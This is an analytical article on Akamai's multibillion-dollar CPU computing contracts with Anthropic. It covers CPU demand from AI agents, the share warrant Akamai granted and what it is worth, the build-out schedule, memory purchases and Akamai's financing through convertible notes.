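| Answers questions from a 115-gigabyte document collection | searching the collection | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules | calculating the molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answers questions from the web | summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Writes code | running commands and Python programs | 25–38% | up to 65% |

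For the fifth agent, which solved math problems with an online calculator, the model took 88% of the time with the slower GPU and 77% with the faster one.

The coding agent is the most relevant to Anthropic, whose models many programmers use. The CPU's share of its running time rose with the faster GPU because only the model's part of the work got quicker. If a task takes 62 seconds on the GPU and 38 on the CPU, a GPU three times as fast cuts the total to about 59 seconds and raises the CPU's share from 38% to 65%. Each new generation of GPUs should have a similar effect unless CPUs improve as quickly.

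The highest figures are probably not typical. The document agent compared each question with the whole collection, although faster approximate methods exist, and the web agent used a CPU program for summaries that a language model could have written. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. A larger model usually takes longer on each step, which lowers the CPU's share of the total time. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

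A coding agent can spend much of its time on the CPU and still use most of its energy on the GPU. On the machine with the faster GPU, Raj and colleagues measured how much energy each processor used beyond what it draws when idle. The CPU's share was 61% for the document agent. For the coding agent, it was 10% to 16% with up to eight tasks at once and 33% with 128.

But having too few CPUs can waste expensive GPUs. When the researchers doubled the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 64 to 128, each machine had more tasks than cores. The average command took 53% longer on one machine and 94% longer on the other, while the model's part of the work took only 6% longer on the faster GPU. The number of tasks completed per second rose by less than a fifth because the GPU had to wait for the CPU.

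### How many cores does an agent need?

A single coding agent seems to need about one core. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent working through 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work by typing commands. They then replayed the recordings on a desktop computer with different CPU settings, feeding in the model's recorded answers so that every run involved the same commands.

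Excluding the model's time, the average task took about 25 seconds on one core and 24 seconds on eight. Raising the cores' clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the typical task only 15% faster, which suggests that the agent spent much of its time waiting, perhaps for a disk or a download. With eight agents running at once, the gain was 34%.

Heavier tools can use more cores. Adiletta and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which going from two cores to eight cut the delay on a question-answering task by a factor of 13. But for ordinary coding work, the number of CPUs a company needs probably depends mostly on how many agents it runs at once.

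These results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a GPU can generate text for 64 agents at once and each running command uses one CPU core. If commands take 38% of an agent's time, about 103 agents will keep the GPU busy, and about 39 of them will be using a core at any moment. If commands take 65% of the time, the GPU can serve about 183 agents, which need about 119 cores.

Anthropic's September contract averages $1.66 billion a year. At an assumed price of 2 cents per core per hour, that would rent about 9.5 million cores, enough to accompany between 80,000 and 240,000 GPUs. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. Still, Anthropic has over 220,000 GPUs at SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone, so the order doesn't look out of proportion.

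GPU servers come with their own CPUs, but an AI company may still rent more, partly because agents use processors in bursts. Yang and colleagues found that the CPUs and GPUs in conventional servers were underused most of the time but briefly came close to their limits. A large separate pool of CPUs can even out these bursts, since thousands of agents rarely run their tests at the same moment. The company can also add CPUs without buying more GPUs.

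### Training, data and serving

Anthropic could also use CPUs to train its models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that led to success. For coding tasks, each attempt needs its own sandbox, and a CPU runs the tests that determine whether the attempt succeeded.

Suppose one round of training consists of 1,000 programming tasks with 64 attempts at each. If each attempt takes 25 seconds on one core, the average for a Terminal-Bench task, the round takes 444 core-hours. That is 27 minutes on 1,000 cores but less than 3 minutes on 10,000. Training can take hundreds or thousands of rounds, and GPUs may sit idle while the slowest attempts finish, so extra CPUs can save more money than they cost.

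CPUs also prepare the text that models learn from by extracting it from web pages, removing duplicates and filtering out junk. The amount of data is enormous, but no user is waiting for the result.

Finally, every request to a model needs some CPU work, such as checking the user's account, storing the conversation and converting text into tokens. The conversion alone can take up to 49% of the time before an answer begins, according to a study by Siavashi and colleagues that Adiletta and colleagues cite. This is an extreme case, because the GPU could reuse earlier processing of part of the text.

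Akamai has said only in general terms what Anthropic will run. Kelly quotes its phrase "accelerating CPU workload demands", which could cover agents, training, data preparation or serving. The people who told Bloomberg Law about the May contract linked it to surging demand for Anthropic's software, which suggests the CPUs are more for serving customers than for training. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that infrastructure spending would keep growing to support "increasingly compute-intensive agentic workloads", as KSL reports, but he was commenting on the industry as a whole. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic wants these CPUs mainly for agents, but Akamai has not announced this.

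### Is there a shortage?

In 2026, there are clearer signs of a shortage of memory than of CPUs. Every open sandbox uses memory, even while its agent is waiting for the model. The Intel machine that Raj and colleagues tested had 512 gigabytes of memory for 64 cores, or 8 gigabytes per core. At that ratio, a million cores need 8 million gigabytes. A memory shortage therefore limits how many CPU servers a company can put into service, even if processors are easy to get.

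*Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a supply agreement for memory and storage with the chipmaker Micron in June 2026. AI developers can usually leave buying these parts to their cloud providers, so Anthropic was probably worried about supply. Akamai had already added about $200 million to its planned 2026 capital expenditure to cover rising hardware prices, according to MarketBeat, and in September it decided to buy memory for the Anthropic contract in advance.

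The evidence on CPUs is less direct. Customers can normally rent them by the hour, so Anthropic's seven-year commitment suggests it doubted it could get enough that way. But it may have committed for that long simply to get a lower price.

### What Anthropic gets from its other suppliers

Most of Anthropic's other large contracts are for AI chips or places to put them. The table lists the main type of capacity each supplier provides.

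| Supplier | Main type of capacity |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's own AI chips, called Trainium, in its cloud |
| Google | Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, in its cloud |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA GPUs in its Azure cloud |
| SpaceX | an entire data center, Colossus 1, with NVIDIA GPUs |
| Nscale | AI cloud computing at a campus in West Virginia |
| TeraWulf | a data center lease in Hawesville, Kentucky |
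| Akamai | dedicated CPUs with managed support |

The SpaceX and TeraWulf sites are far larger than those Akamai normally rents. Akamai looks for 5 to 20 megawatts at a time. The Next Web reports that Colossus 1 gives Anthropic more than 300 megawatts, and the TeraWulf lease provides about 401 megawatts for 20 years, according to Riley.

Such small sites are much less of a problem for running agents than for training a large model. One agent's sandbox rarely needs to communicate with another's, so a company can divide a million sandboxes among 20 buildings almost as easily as it can put them in one. Moving this work to Akamai also lets Anthropic keep the power and space at its largest sites for AI chips.

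But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out CPUs too, in much greater numbers than Akamai. Anthropic could have asked any of them for more.

### Why Akamai?

Leighton said Anthropic chose Akamai for its ability to build and operate AI infrastructure at scale. He also cited its growing global network and its long experience with the world's largest companies, Riley reports. But he was speaking for the seller, and Anthropic had declined to comment on the May contract. A simpler possibility is that Akamai could supply the capacity when Anthropic needed it.

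The many locations are probably the weakest of these reasons. On the August earnings call, seven weeks before Akamai announced the September contract, Leighton presented Akamai's CPUs as a way to run agents within milliseconds of their users. But a coding agent's sandbox mostly exchanges messages with the model, not the user, and practice environments for training have no user at all. Even if the sandbox is 4,000 kilometers from the model, a round trip through optical fiber takes about 40 milliseconds. A task with 100 steps would lose 4 seconds, which hardly matters if the task takes several minutes.

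Akamai has to buy new equipment for the contract, so Anthropic is evidently not just getting spare time on servers already in 4,300 locations. Akamai could still spread the new machines across many cities. That would help if some of Anthropic's customers want their data to stay in their own country, and an outage at one site would interrupt fewer agents. But the customer for Akamai's $200 million GPU cluster accepted a single data center, and Anthropic may not need many sites either.

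Akamai's experience is a better reason. It has run large numbers of CPUs since the 1990s, and through Linode it has long experience of letting strangers run their own programs on shared machines without harming one another. Agents require similar precautions, because nobody checks every command before it runs. Akamai sells an Agent Sandbox, although its product list doesn't show whether Anthropic uses it. Experience also matters because Anthropic's payments depend on Akamai keeping the machines available. This could explain why Anthropic preferred Akamai to a newly founded cloud company, but not why it preferred Akamai to Amazon or Google, which have at least as much experience.

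The remaining reason, and probably the main one, is that Akamai could supply capacity. Anthropic signed contracts with one supplier after another in 2026, which suggests that no single supplier could meet its needs. Akamai had customers' trust, relationships with data center owners around the world and enough cash flow to start ordering equipment.

Akamai did not have a stock of idle machines. In August its GPUs were sold out, and JPMorgan analyst Samit Chatterjee asked whether this would limit new contracts. Leighton answered that Akamai was ordering more hardware and expected to keep signing customers, Barchart reports. Akamai took the same approach with Anthropic's CPUs. It signed the contract first and is buying most of the equipment afterwards. It offered Anthropic a willingness to build quickly and pay for the machines up front.

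Anthropic may also have chosen Akamai partly because the two don't compete. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, but Akamai doesn't develop large ones. Anthropic cares about this to some degree, since it can leave the contract if one of its competitors takes control of Akamai. But Anthropic buys far more computing from Google than from Akamai, so competing with Anthropic doesn't rule out a supplier.

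Anthropic's reason for choosing Akamai affects how likely it is to buy the optional $9 billion of further capacity. If it chose Akamai because other providers were short of CPUs, it may go elsewhere once they have more, though it would have a reason to stay if it found that Akamai runs the machines unusually well.

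## Why did Akamai give Anthropic the right to buy its shares?

The warrant that came with the September contract covers about 5% of Akamai's shares. Anthropic gets more of the warrant as it orders more computing, so the warrant works much like a volume discount paid in shares. Akamai had never before included a warrant in a customer's cloud contract, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026). Leighton called it "a serious step" and said it "helps bring the companies together".

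### How the warrant works

Akamai issued the warrant on September 18, 2026, the day it signed the two project plans. The warrant lets Anthropic buy up to 387,051 shares of a new class of preferred stock. Each converts into 20 ordinary ("common") shares, so the warrant covers 7,741,020 common shares.

According to *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the filed warrant lets Anthropic buy preferred shares at an exercise price of $2,226.60 each, or $111.33 per common share. The common-share price was the stock's average over the 30 trading days before September 18, weighted by trading volume. To buy all the shares, Anthropic would have to pay $861.8 million in cash by September 2033.

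The warrant vests in four parts, so Anthropic gains the right to buy the shares in stages. The percentages below are based on the 143.7 million common shares that Akamai's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports for August 3.

| What Anthropic has to do | Common shares that vest | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Make its first payment under Project Plan 3 | 3,096,408 | 2.2% |
| Commit $3 billion beyond the $11.6 billion | 1,548,204 | 3.2% |
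| Commit $6 billion beyond it | 1,548,204 | 4.3% |
| Commit $9 billion beyond it | 1,548,204 | 5.4% |

Project Plan 3 is one of the two September orders. (Its number implies at least one earlier order, which fits with Anthropic having been the customer in May.)

Anthropic earns the right to buy more shares per dollar on later orders. It can buy one share for every $3,746 it commits under the original $11.6 billion, and one for every $1,938 under the optional $9 billion. Ordinary volume discounts also tend to grow as the customer buys more. But the price of the extra computing is still open, so Akamai could charge more for it to recover the cost of the shares, if Anthropic agreed.

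### Shares without votes

Anthropic's preferred shares would have no votes. They would receive the same dividends as the common shares they convert into, and the same portion of whatever was left if Akamai closed down. Anthropic can't convert them while it or a wholly owned subsidiary holds them, but Novaknown explains that they turn into common stock automatically when Anthropic transfers them to somebody else. Anthropic can therefore profit from a rise in Akamai's share price but can't vote on its directors or on a takeover.

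The warrant also limits who can buy the shares from Anthropic. The limit depends on a definition of "competitor" that Akamai blacked out in the public version.

### What happens if Anthropic doesn't pay?

Akamai can take back the part of the warrant tied to a contract if Anthropic fails to pay for the computing, Cape Fear Advisors reports. It can do so even after Anthropic has bought the shares. This protects Akamai if, for example, Anthropic commits another $3 billion in 2028, receives the right to buy 1.5 million more shares, and then doesn't pay. No more of the warrant vests while a payment is overdue, and if a contract ends before Anthropic reaches a threshold, the unvested part lapses.

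Anthropic has some protection too. Akamai can't take the shares back while Anthropic is disputing the bill in good faith, and it must first give written notice and allow time to pay. Akamai also blacked out how much time it must allow.

Akamai's right covers shares that have already become common stock, which Anthropic would have to give up without compensation. This could be hard to enforce, since the shares become common stock only once Anthropic no longer holds them. But the right gives Anthropic a reason to wait before exercising the warrant, because it might lose both the shares and the money it paid for them.

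### What is the warrant worth?

If Anthropic exercised the warrant, its gain would be the number of shares times the difference between the market price and $111.33. At $149, about the stock's price on May 8 according to Reuters, the gain would be $37.67 per share. The table shows the total gain at several prices.

| Price of an Akamai share | Gain on the first 40% | Gain on the whole warrant |
|---|---|---|
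| $111.33 or less | nothing | nothing |
| $149 | $117 million | $292 million |
| $200 | $275 million | $686 million |
| $300 | $584 million | $1.46 billion |

Before it expires, a warrant is worth more than its holder would gain by exercising it now, because the holder gains if the share price rises but can't lose more than the warrant itself if it falls. Suppose Akamai's stock is at $149 and is equally likely to be at $249 or $49 in 2033, so that the average is still $149. Anthropic would make $137.67 per share at the higher price and nothing at the lower one, an average of about $69, compared with $37.67 if it exercised now. By waiting, Anthropic also keeps its $862 million for longer, which at 4% interest would earn about $34 million a year.

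The Black-Scholes formula, a standard way to value such rights, gives a rough estimate. Assume 40% annual volatility (a measure of how much the share price moves), 4% interest, no dividends and seven years to run. The right to buy one share is then worth about $54 when the stock is at $111.33 and $85 when it is at $149. The whole warrant is worth about $420 million at the lower price and $660 million at the higher one.

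These figures are probably too high for the warrant as it stands, because 60% of it vests only if Anthropic places orders it may never place. They are also sensitive to the assumptions. For example, the $54 would fall to about $45 with volatility of 30% and rise to about $63 with volatility of 50%.

### How the warrant reduces Akamai's revenue

American accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a reduction of revenue. If a company sells something for $100 and gives the buyer $2 worth of its shares, it reports $98 of revenue, because that is in effect the price.

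The company normally values the shares or warrants on the day it grants them and deducts that amount from the contract's revenue over time. At $54 per share, the first 40% of the warrant would be worth about $168 million, or 1.4% of the $11.6 billion. Anthropic would still pay Akamai $11.6 billion, but Akamai would report about $24 million less revenue per year than it received. Akamai also has to estimate how much of the other 60% will vest. If Akamai's share price later doubled, the warrant would be worth much more to Anthropic, but Akamai's reported revenue would normally stay the same.

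Akamai had not disclosed a value for the warrant when Cape Fear Advisors wrote about it in late September. The cost of a warrant like this can take a long time to appear in the seller's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors mentions a seller that had paid its customer $350 million in equity and, nine months later, still hadn't recorded $349 million of it on its income statement. Anthropic's accounts will probably show the effects sooner, since companies that hold a stake in a supplier often have to count changes in the stake's value as gains or losses each quarter.

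A warrant can sharply reduce reported revenue when it is large relative to sales. Plug Power, which makes hydrogen fuel cells, reported negative revenue for the last quarter of 2020, mainly because of a warrant it had given Amazon. The effect at Akamai should be far smaller, because the warrant's estimated cost is well under 1% of annual revenue.

### What do other shareholders lose?

When a company issues new shares, its existing shareholders own a smaller portion of it, which is called dilution. If Anthropic bought all 7.7 million shares, Akamai would have about 151.5 million. A shareholder who owns 1% of the company now would then own 0.95%. The new shares equal 5.4% of Akamai's current total, but Anthropic would own 5.1% of the company because its purchase increases that total.

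But Akamai would also receive $862 million, so the financial loss would be less than 5%. At $149 per share, Akamai's existing stock is worth about $21.4 billion. Adding the $862 million and dividing by the larger number of shares gives about $147 per share, a loss of roughly $2, or 1.3%. Akamai could also use the money to buy back 5.8 million shares at $149, leaving only about 2 million more shares outstanding than before.

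Akamai has regularly bought back its own stock. In August it reported buying 3 million shares in the second quarter of 2026 at an average of $134.54. In September it offered Anthropic new shares for 17% less than that average. At the second quarter's pace, buybacks would take almost eight months to offset the whole warrant.

Besides the warrant, Akamai's convertible notes could also lead to new shares. Holders can exchange this kind of debt for shares or their value. Akamai completed a sale of $2.5 billion of the notes on November 12, according to its *Newsroom*.

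### Warrants at a cent a share

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, has given customers much more generous warrants. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. In February 2026 it gave Meta a warrant for the same number of shares at the same price. Both warrants vest as the customer takes up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

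A warrant to buy shares at one cent each is worth almost as much as the shares themselves. If Akamai had set that price, Anthropic's full warrant would have been worth $862 million with the stock at $111.33, and $431 million even if the stock then fell by half. The actual exercise price is $111.33, so Anthropic gains only if Akamai's shares rise above that. AMD's price targets have a similar purpose, but once they are met, OpenAI or Meta keeps nearly the full value of each share.

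A closer comparison is CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs for AI. In March 2025 it agreed to give OpenAI $350 million of its shares as part of a contract worth up to $11.9 billion. (This is probably the $350 million in Cape Fear Advisors' example.) CoreWeave's contract was almost the same size as Akamai's, but the shares were worth 2.9% of it, about twice the percentage estimated for the first part of Anthropic's warrant.

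### Is this circular financing?

Novaknown describes the warrant as a particularly direct version of the reciprocal deals that worry investors in AI infrastructure. In many of these deals, the supplier invests in the customer. In November 2025, for example, NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing that would run on NVIDIA's chips.

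Critics worry that a supplier in such a deal is partly paying for its own sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue even though no new money has come in from outside. Investors may then overestimate demand. The usual defense is that the AI company has plenty of paying customers, and that the supplier wants to own part of a fast-growing business. This defense is reasonable if the investment is small compared with the AI company's revenue from its own customers, but much weaker if the AI company couldn't pay the supplier without it.

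This worry hardly applies to Akamai's warrant. Akamai gives Anthropic no cash, and if Anthropic exercises the warrant, it pays Akamai. Anthropic could then sell the shares, but at $149 each its gain on the first 40% would be $117 million. That is about 1% of what it has to pay for the computing, so it clearly isn't relying on the warrant to pay its bills.

A more realistic problem is that the warrant links the two companies' fortunes, though the computing contract links them far more. If Anthropic stopped paying, Akamai would have billions of dollars' worth of machines and no customer for them. Its share price would presumably collapse, making the warrant worthless.

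### Did Akamai have to offer it?

Akamai has good reasons to prefer a discount in shares to one in cash. It needs its cash for the equipment, and a discount in shares costs shareholders nothing if the share price stays below $111.33. But the cost of the warrant has no upper limit, unlike the fixed cost of a cash discount.

Less flatteringly, Akamai may have needed to give away part of the company to win the order. The exercise price supports this view a little because it is an average from before the contract became public, so Anthropic stood to gain if news of its order raised the stock. The stock then rose 22% in extended trading, KSL reports. If the stock had started at $111.33, that rise alone would have given the full warrant an exercise value of about $190 million.

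Cape Fear Advisors compares Akamai's contract to Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which costs about $1.25 billion a month, nine times as much as Akamai's. Anthropic gets no equity from SpaceX, and after the first three months either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors infers that Akamai gave the warrant in return for Anthropic's long commitment, not because of the size of the order.

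That is plausible, but the May contract is just as long, and Akamai gave no warrant with it. Anthropic probably had more bargaining power in September, when it could offer an order over six times as large and the prospect of $9 billion more. SpaceX had scarce GPUs to offer and may not have needed to add anything.

The warrant may have helped Akamai win the original order, but it gives Anthropic only a modest incentive to place the next one. Suppose Anthropic is considering another $3 billion purchase in 2028, with Akamai's stock at $149. The shares that would vest have an exercise value of $58 million, and the right to buy them is worth about $118 million under the Black-Scholes formula, or 3.9% of the order. Anthropic would save $150 million by buying from a competitor that offered the same computing for 5% less.

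## What must Akamai build, and by when?

Akamai estimates it will need about $5.5 billion of capital expenditure to serve Anthropic's $11.6 billion commitment, or about 47 cents per dollar of the contract. *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Akamai's investor presentation projects first service in late 2027, a fuller ramp through 2028 and eventually an annual run rate of about $1.7 billion.

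Spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2028, $5.5 billion is about $204 million a month. Akamai spent about that much on all its businesses in the entire first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic also bought the optional $9 billion of capacity, Akamai would need roughly another $4.3 billion of equipment at the same ratio.

Anthropic will have to wait longer than Akamai's other large customers. Revenue usually starts six to nine months after Akamai signs a large contract, but the gap for Anthropic's contract is more than a year. The ramp through 2028 may be partly due to the two project plans having separate starting dates.

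### From order to first payment

A CPU server is essentially a circuit board with one or two processors, memory modules, storage drives and a network card. Once a manufacturer has all the parts, it assembles and tests the machine and ships it to a data center. Technicians there mount it in a rack, a metal frame that holds dozens of servers, and connect it to power and the network. Akamai then installs its software and looks for faults. In contracts of this kind, the customer normally runs its own tests too and starts paying once it accepts the capacity.

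Akamai has to prepare the buildings at the same time. Each needs floor space, cooling, enough electricity and some backup power. It also needs fiber links to the rest of Akamai's network and to the data centers where Anthropic's models run, because an agent's sandbox and its model exchange messages at every step.

Service can't start until the last item arrives. If the building has no power until December 2027, service starts in December even if the servers are ready in September. A missing part can also delay a server, which can't start up without memory.

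### Why buy memory more than a year early?

When Akamai announced the contract, it also raised its planned 2026 capital expenditure by about $1.7 billion to secure parts in advance, including memory. The announcement came six days before the end of the third quarter, so Akamai would have to spend nearly all of the increase in the fourth. The increase is almost twice Akamai's capital expenditure in the first nine months of the year.

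The reason is that memory has become expensive and hard to get. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's working memory for computers. They also make the stacked memory that AI chips need, which competes with ordinary server memory for factory capacity. A new factory takes years to build, so supply can't catch up quickly. In its quarterly report for June, Akamai describes a significant increase in server and memory costs and attributes it to the hyperscalers, which buy enormous numbers of servers.

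In the first quarter of 2026, Akamai spent slightly less than planned, partly because components were cheaper than expected, according to a summary by VectorShift (2026). It later had to add about $200 million to its budget for the year to cover rising hardware prices.

Buying early ties up $1.7 billion, which costs $68 million a year at 4% interest, whereas a 30% price increase would add $510 million to the bill. Early buying also protects the rest of the project. If the $1.7 billion is the first part of the $5.5 billion, as seems likely, a memory shortage in 2027 could leave much of the other $3.8 billion of equipment idle.

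The risk is that memory prices fall, because manufacturers tend to expand during a shortage and then have too much to sell. If the price halved before Akamai needed the modules, it would have overpaid by $850 million, or about half a year of revenue from the contract at its full run rate. I think most buyers in Akamai's position would still do the same, because Anthropic pays only for capacity that works.

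Riley reports that Micron is also an investor in Anthropic, but the size of Akamai's purchase suggests that Akamai isn't relying on memory from Micron's supply agreement with Anthropic.

### Jabil and Lenovo

Much of the memory will come through Jabil, an American company that manufactures electronics for other firms. Akamai has authorized Jabil to buy about $1.7 billion worth under an existing services agreement, according to KSL. Akamai's filings say that Akamai pays for the memory when it arrives, and Jabil buys it back at cost as it uses it.

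For example, if $100 million of memory arrives in December 2026, Akamai pays for it then. If Jabil puts $40 million of it into servers the following June, Jabil pays Akamai $40 million and presumably includes that amount in the price of the finished servers. Akamai therefore bears the cost of the memory only once, but it pays six months before the memory goes into servers.

Akamai also bears the risk of price changes. If the market price halves between December and June, Jabil still pays $40 million for that memory and bills Akamai for it. This suits Jabil because contract manufacturers earn thin margins, and few would want to hold $1.7 billion of parts for a single customer. Akamai's risk is reduced because server memory is fairly standard. If the Anthropic project changed, Akamai could use the modules in servers for other customers or sell them.

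The second supplier is Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that also sells servers. It will provide hardware, software and services under a seven-year statement of work, which sets out what a supplier must deliver. The services are probably more important than they sound, because if Akamai installs 50,000 servers and 3% of them need a repair each year, that is about four repairs a day.

Anthropic's orders also last seven years, but they may not cover the same period. If Lenovo's arrangement began in September 2026, it would end in September 2033, more than a year before the end of an Anthropic order that started in late 2027. Akamai would then need to extend the arrangement or look after the machines another way.

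The figure of $1.7 billion has now come up three times, with three different meanings:

| About $1.7 billion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Increase in 2026 capital expenditure | spending to secure parts early, including memory |
| Jabil's authorization | memory that Jabil may buy for Akamai |
| Run rate | yearly revenue from the September contract at full capacity |

The first two amounts probably overlap a lot, since both include memory, so their $3.4 billion total likely overstates what Akamai is spending on parts. The filings don't show how much they overlap. Some of Jabil's memory might arrive in 2027, for example, and some of the extra 2026 spending might go on processors or drives.

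### Space and power

Akamai rents space for its servers in other companies' data centers (co-location). This cost $99 million, including electricity, in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from a year earlier. These are running costs, so they come on top of the $5.5 billion.

Competition for space, including from hyperscalers, has pushed Akamai into longer leases with fixed financial commitments. Akamai says it spreads the cost of each commitment evenly over the lease, so it sometimes bears costs before a site is fully in use. For example, if a site costs $12 million a year and its servers go into service nine months into the lease, Akamai incurs $9 million of costs before any customer pays.

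In their accounts of the September contract, Riley, KSL and Nordqvist name no sites and give no figure in megawatts. If the contract pays for about 9.5 million cores and each needs 5 to 10 watts, including its share of memory and cooling, the total is roughly 50 to 95 megawatts. That would fill five to ten 10-megawatt sites, a normal size for Akamai's cloud business. The number of cores could be wrong by a factor of three, so the true figure might be below 20 megawatts or close to 300. Even the top of that range is less than Anthropic gets from Colossus 1 alone.

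CPU servers are also easier to house than GPU servers. A rack of ordinary CPU servers usually draws far less electricity and gives off less heat, so more existing buildings can accommodate it. Akamai can also divide the machines among several buildings.

Using several small sites, however, increases the risk that at least one will be late, because each needs its own lease, power supply, network links and technicians. If each of ten sites has a 90% chance that it will open on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten will is 35%.

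### What does a delay cost?

Each seven-year term starts when its own service starts, so a late start postpones payments to Akamai rather than canceling them. For example, if one of the two project plans accounted for half of the $11.6 billion, and a late shipment of memory moved its start from November 2027 to February 2028, Akamai would still receive that $5.8 billion, but payments would start three months later.

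About $207 million then effectively moves to the end of the term. At 4% interest, waiting for the money costs Akamai about $50 million. Akamai also has to pay rent during the delay, and its equipment gets older. Even without a delay, memory bought at the end of 2026 would be almost eight years old when the term ended.

One late site could matter much more or much less than this, depending on how the contract defines the start of service. Say the same plan uses ten equal sites, and one opens six months after the others. There are three possibilities:

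- **Each site has its own seven years.** About $41 million of revenue moves to the end of the contract.
- **The plan's seven years start with the first site.** The late site has only six and a half years left, so Akamai loses the $41 million unless the contract lets it make up the time.
- **The plan's seven years start when all ten sites are ready.** The whole plan waits for the last site, and about $414 million moves to the end.

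The later end date protects Akamai if all the capacity is late, but may not if only part of it is. Akamai would probably prefer the first arrangement, which lets it start earning money from each site as soon as that site works.

### Is the May capacity on schedule?

The $1.8 billion contract from May has a much tighter deadline, with the first revenue due in the fourth quarter of 2026, five to eight months after signing. Akamai needs about $850 million of equipment for it, if the equipment costs as much per dollar of revenue as in the September contract. This estimate is rough because the hardware may be different.

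Akamai doesn't need to have all of this running by the end of 2026 to meet its forecast of $20 million to $25 million. The contract averages about $64 million a quarter over its seven years. Capacity that grew steadily from nothing on October 1 to about 70% of the total on December 31 would bring in around $22.5 million. But if the same growth began a month later, the quarter's revenue would be only about $10 million, though the contract as a whole would hardly change.

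Construction had barely affected Akamai's accounts by the end of June 2026. Akamai reports that it paid $417.6 million for equipment and the development of its own software in the first half of the year, slightly less than a year earlier. Between the first and second quarters, depreciation of network equipment (the gradual deduction of its cost from profit) and co-location costs each rose by less than 1%. This isn't alarming, because the contract was less than two months old and equipment takes time to arrive.

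Capital expenditure then rose to $464 million in the third quarter, more than Akamai had spent in the whole first half. Some of this probably paid for the late shipment of GPUs that arrived in July, which had nothing to do with Anthropic as far as we know. The headline of IT-Times' *Akamai im 3. Quartal* (2026) reports high cloud demand and declining profitability. Akamai's spending on capacity that isn't yet earning money would lower profitability, but rising costs elsewhere in the company could too.

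These figures are consistent with a start in the fourth quarter, but they don't separate the May contract from Akamai's other projects. The company's longer-term timetable seems intact, since it still expected in November that its 2026 contracts would reach their full run rate by the end of 2028.

The fourth-quarter results, which Akamai normally publishes in February, should provide better evidence. But CIS revenue for the quarter will also include revenue from customers who were waiting for the delayed GPUs, so the total could be strong even if the May capacity was late. Akamai would have to report the contract's revenue separately to show whether that capacity was on time.

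## How is the construction paid for, and can it earn a return?

Akamai is paying for most of the construction with borrowed money. It sold $3.5 billion of convertible notes in May 2026 and another $2.5 billion in November. The $6 billion total is slightly more than the $5.5 billion that the equipment for Anthropic's September order will cost. On reasonable assumptions, the order will earn that money back in the fifth or sixth year of the seven-year contract.

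### Cash coming in and going out

At the end of June 2026, Akamai had $4.616 billion in cash and securities, up from $1.9 billion at the end of 2025. The May notes raised more than the full increase. Operations brought in $326 million of cash in the second quarter, down from $459 million a year earlier. About half of that drop came from a faster rise in customers' unpaid bills, which is usually temporary.

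Akamai spent $226 million of the $326 million on equipment and software development. That left $100 million, but it spent $410 million buying back its own shares in the same quarter. The buyback looks odd for a company that had just signed a $1.8 billion contract and would have to build for it. One possible reason is that companies often buy back shares when they sell convertible notes, to soften a fall in the stock price. Many buyers of the notes protect themselves by betting against the stock, which pushes the price down.

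In August Akamai paused the buybacks, although its board had authorized another $565 million. McGowan said on the earnings call that the company wanted to use its available cash for growth, and that it hadn't seen an opportunity like this in a very long time.

### What do zero-interest notes cost?

On May 18 Akamai announced that it would sell $2.6 billion of convertible notes, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It ended up selling $1.5 billion due in 2030 and $1.5 billion due in 2032, and the buyers used an option to buy another $500 million.

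The notes pay no interest. Investors accept this because they gain if Akamai's stock does well. Suppose a $1,000 note converts into 5 shares, so that the conversion price is $200. If the stock is below $200 when the note falls due, the investor gets the $1,000 back. If it is at $260, the investor gets $1,300. (These prices are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The extra $300 would come at the expense of Akamai's shareholders, so the company bought a hedge. This contract pays Akamai the difference if the stock rises above the conversion price. Akamai recovered part of the hedge's cost by selling warrants with an exercise price higher than the conversion price. If the exercise price were $300, for example, the hedge would protect shareholders while the stock was between $200 and $300, but they would lose out again above $300. These warrants are separate from Anthropic's.

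The hedge cost Akamai $894 million and the warrants brought in $657 million, for a net cost of $237 million. Fees added about $47 million. In effect, Akamai received $3.2 billion and has to repay $3.5 billion after an average of roughly five years, equivalent to about 1.7% interest a year. That is very cheap, but the rate leaves out what shareholders would lose if the stock rose above the warrants' exercise price.

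For now, Akamai earns more interest than it pays. In the second quarter it received $32 million on its cash and securities and paid $9 million on its debt. Its interest income will shrink as it spends its cash on servers.

### The banks' debt limit

Akamai also has a credit agreement with a group of banks, which limits its debt relative to its earnings. On the day Akamai announced the May notes, the banks raised the limit to 4.75 times earnings. Agreements like this usually count earnings over four quarters, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

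Akamai was probably close to even the higher limit. It had $7.56 billion of convertible notes on its balance sheet at the end of June. Its adjusted earnings on this measure were $416 million in the second quarter, or $1.66 billion annualized, so the ratio was about 4.5.

The higher limit covered only the four-quarter periods ending on June 30 and September 30. The November notes came after both dates and would raise the ratio to about 6 on the same rough calculation. Akamai therefore probably needed the banks to change the agreement again, unless the agreement lets it subtract its cash from its debt.

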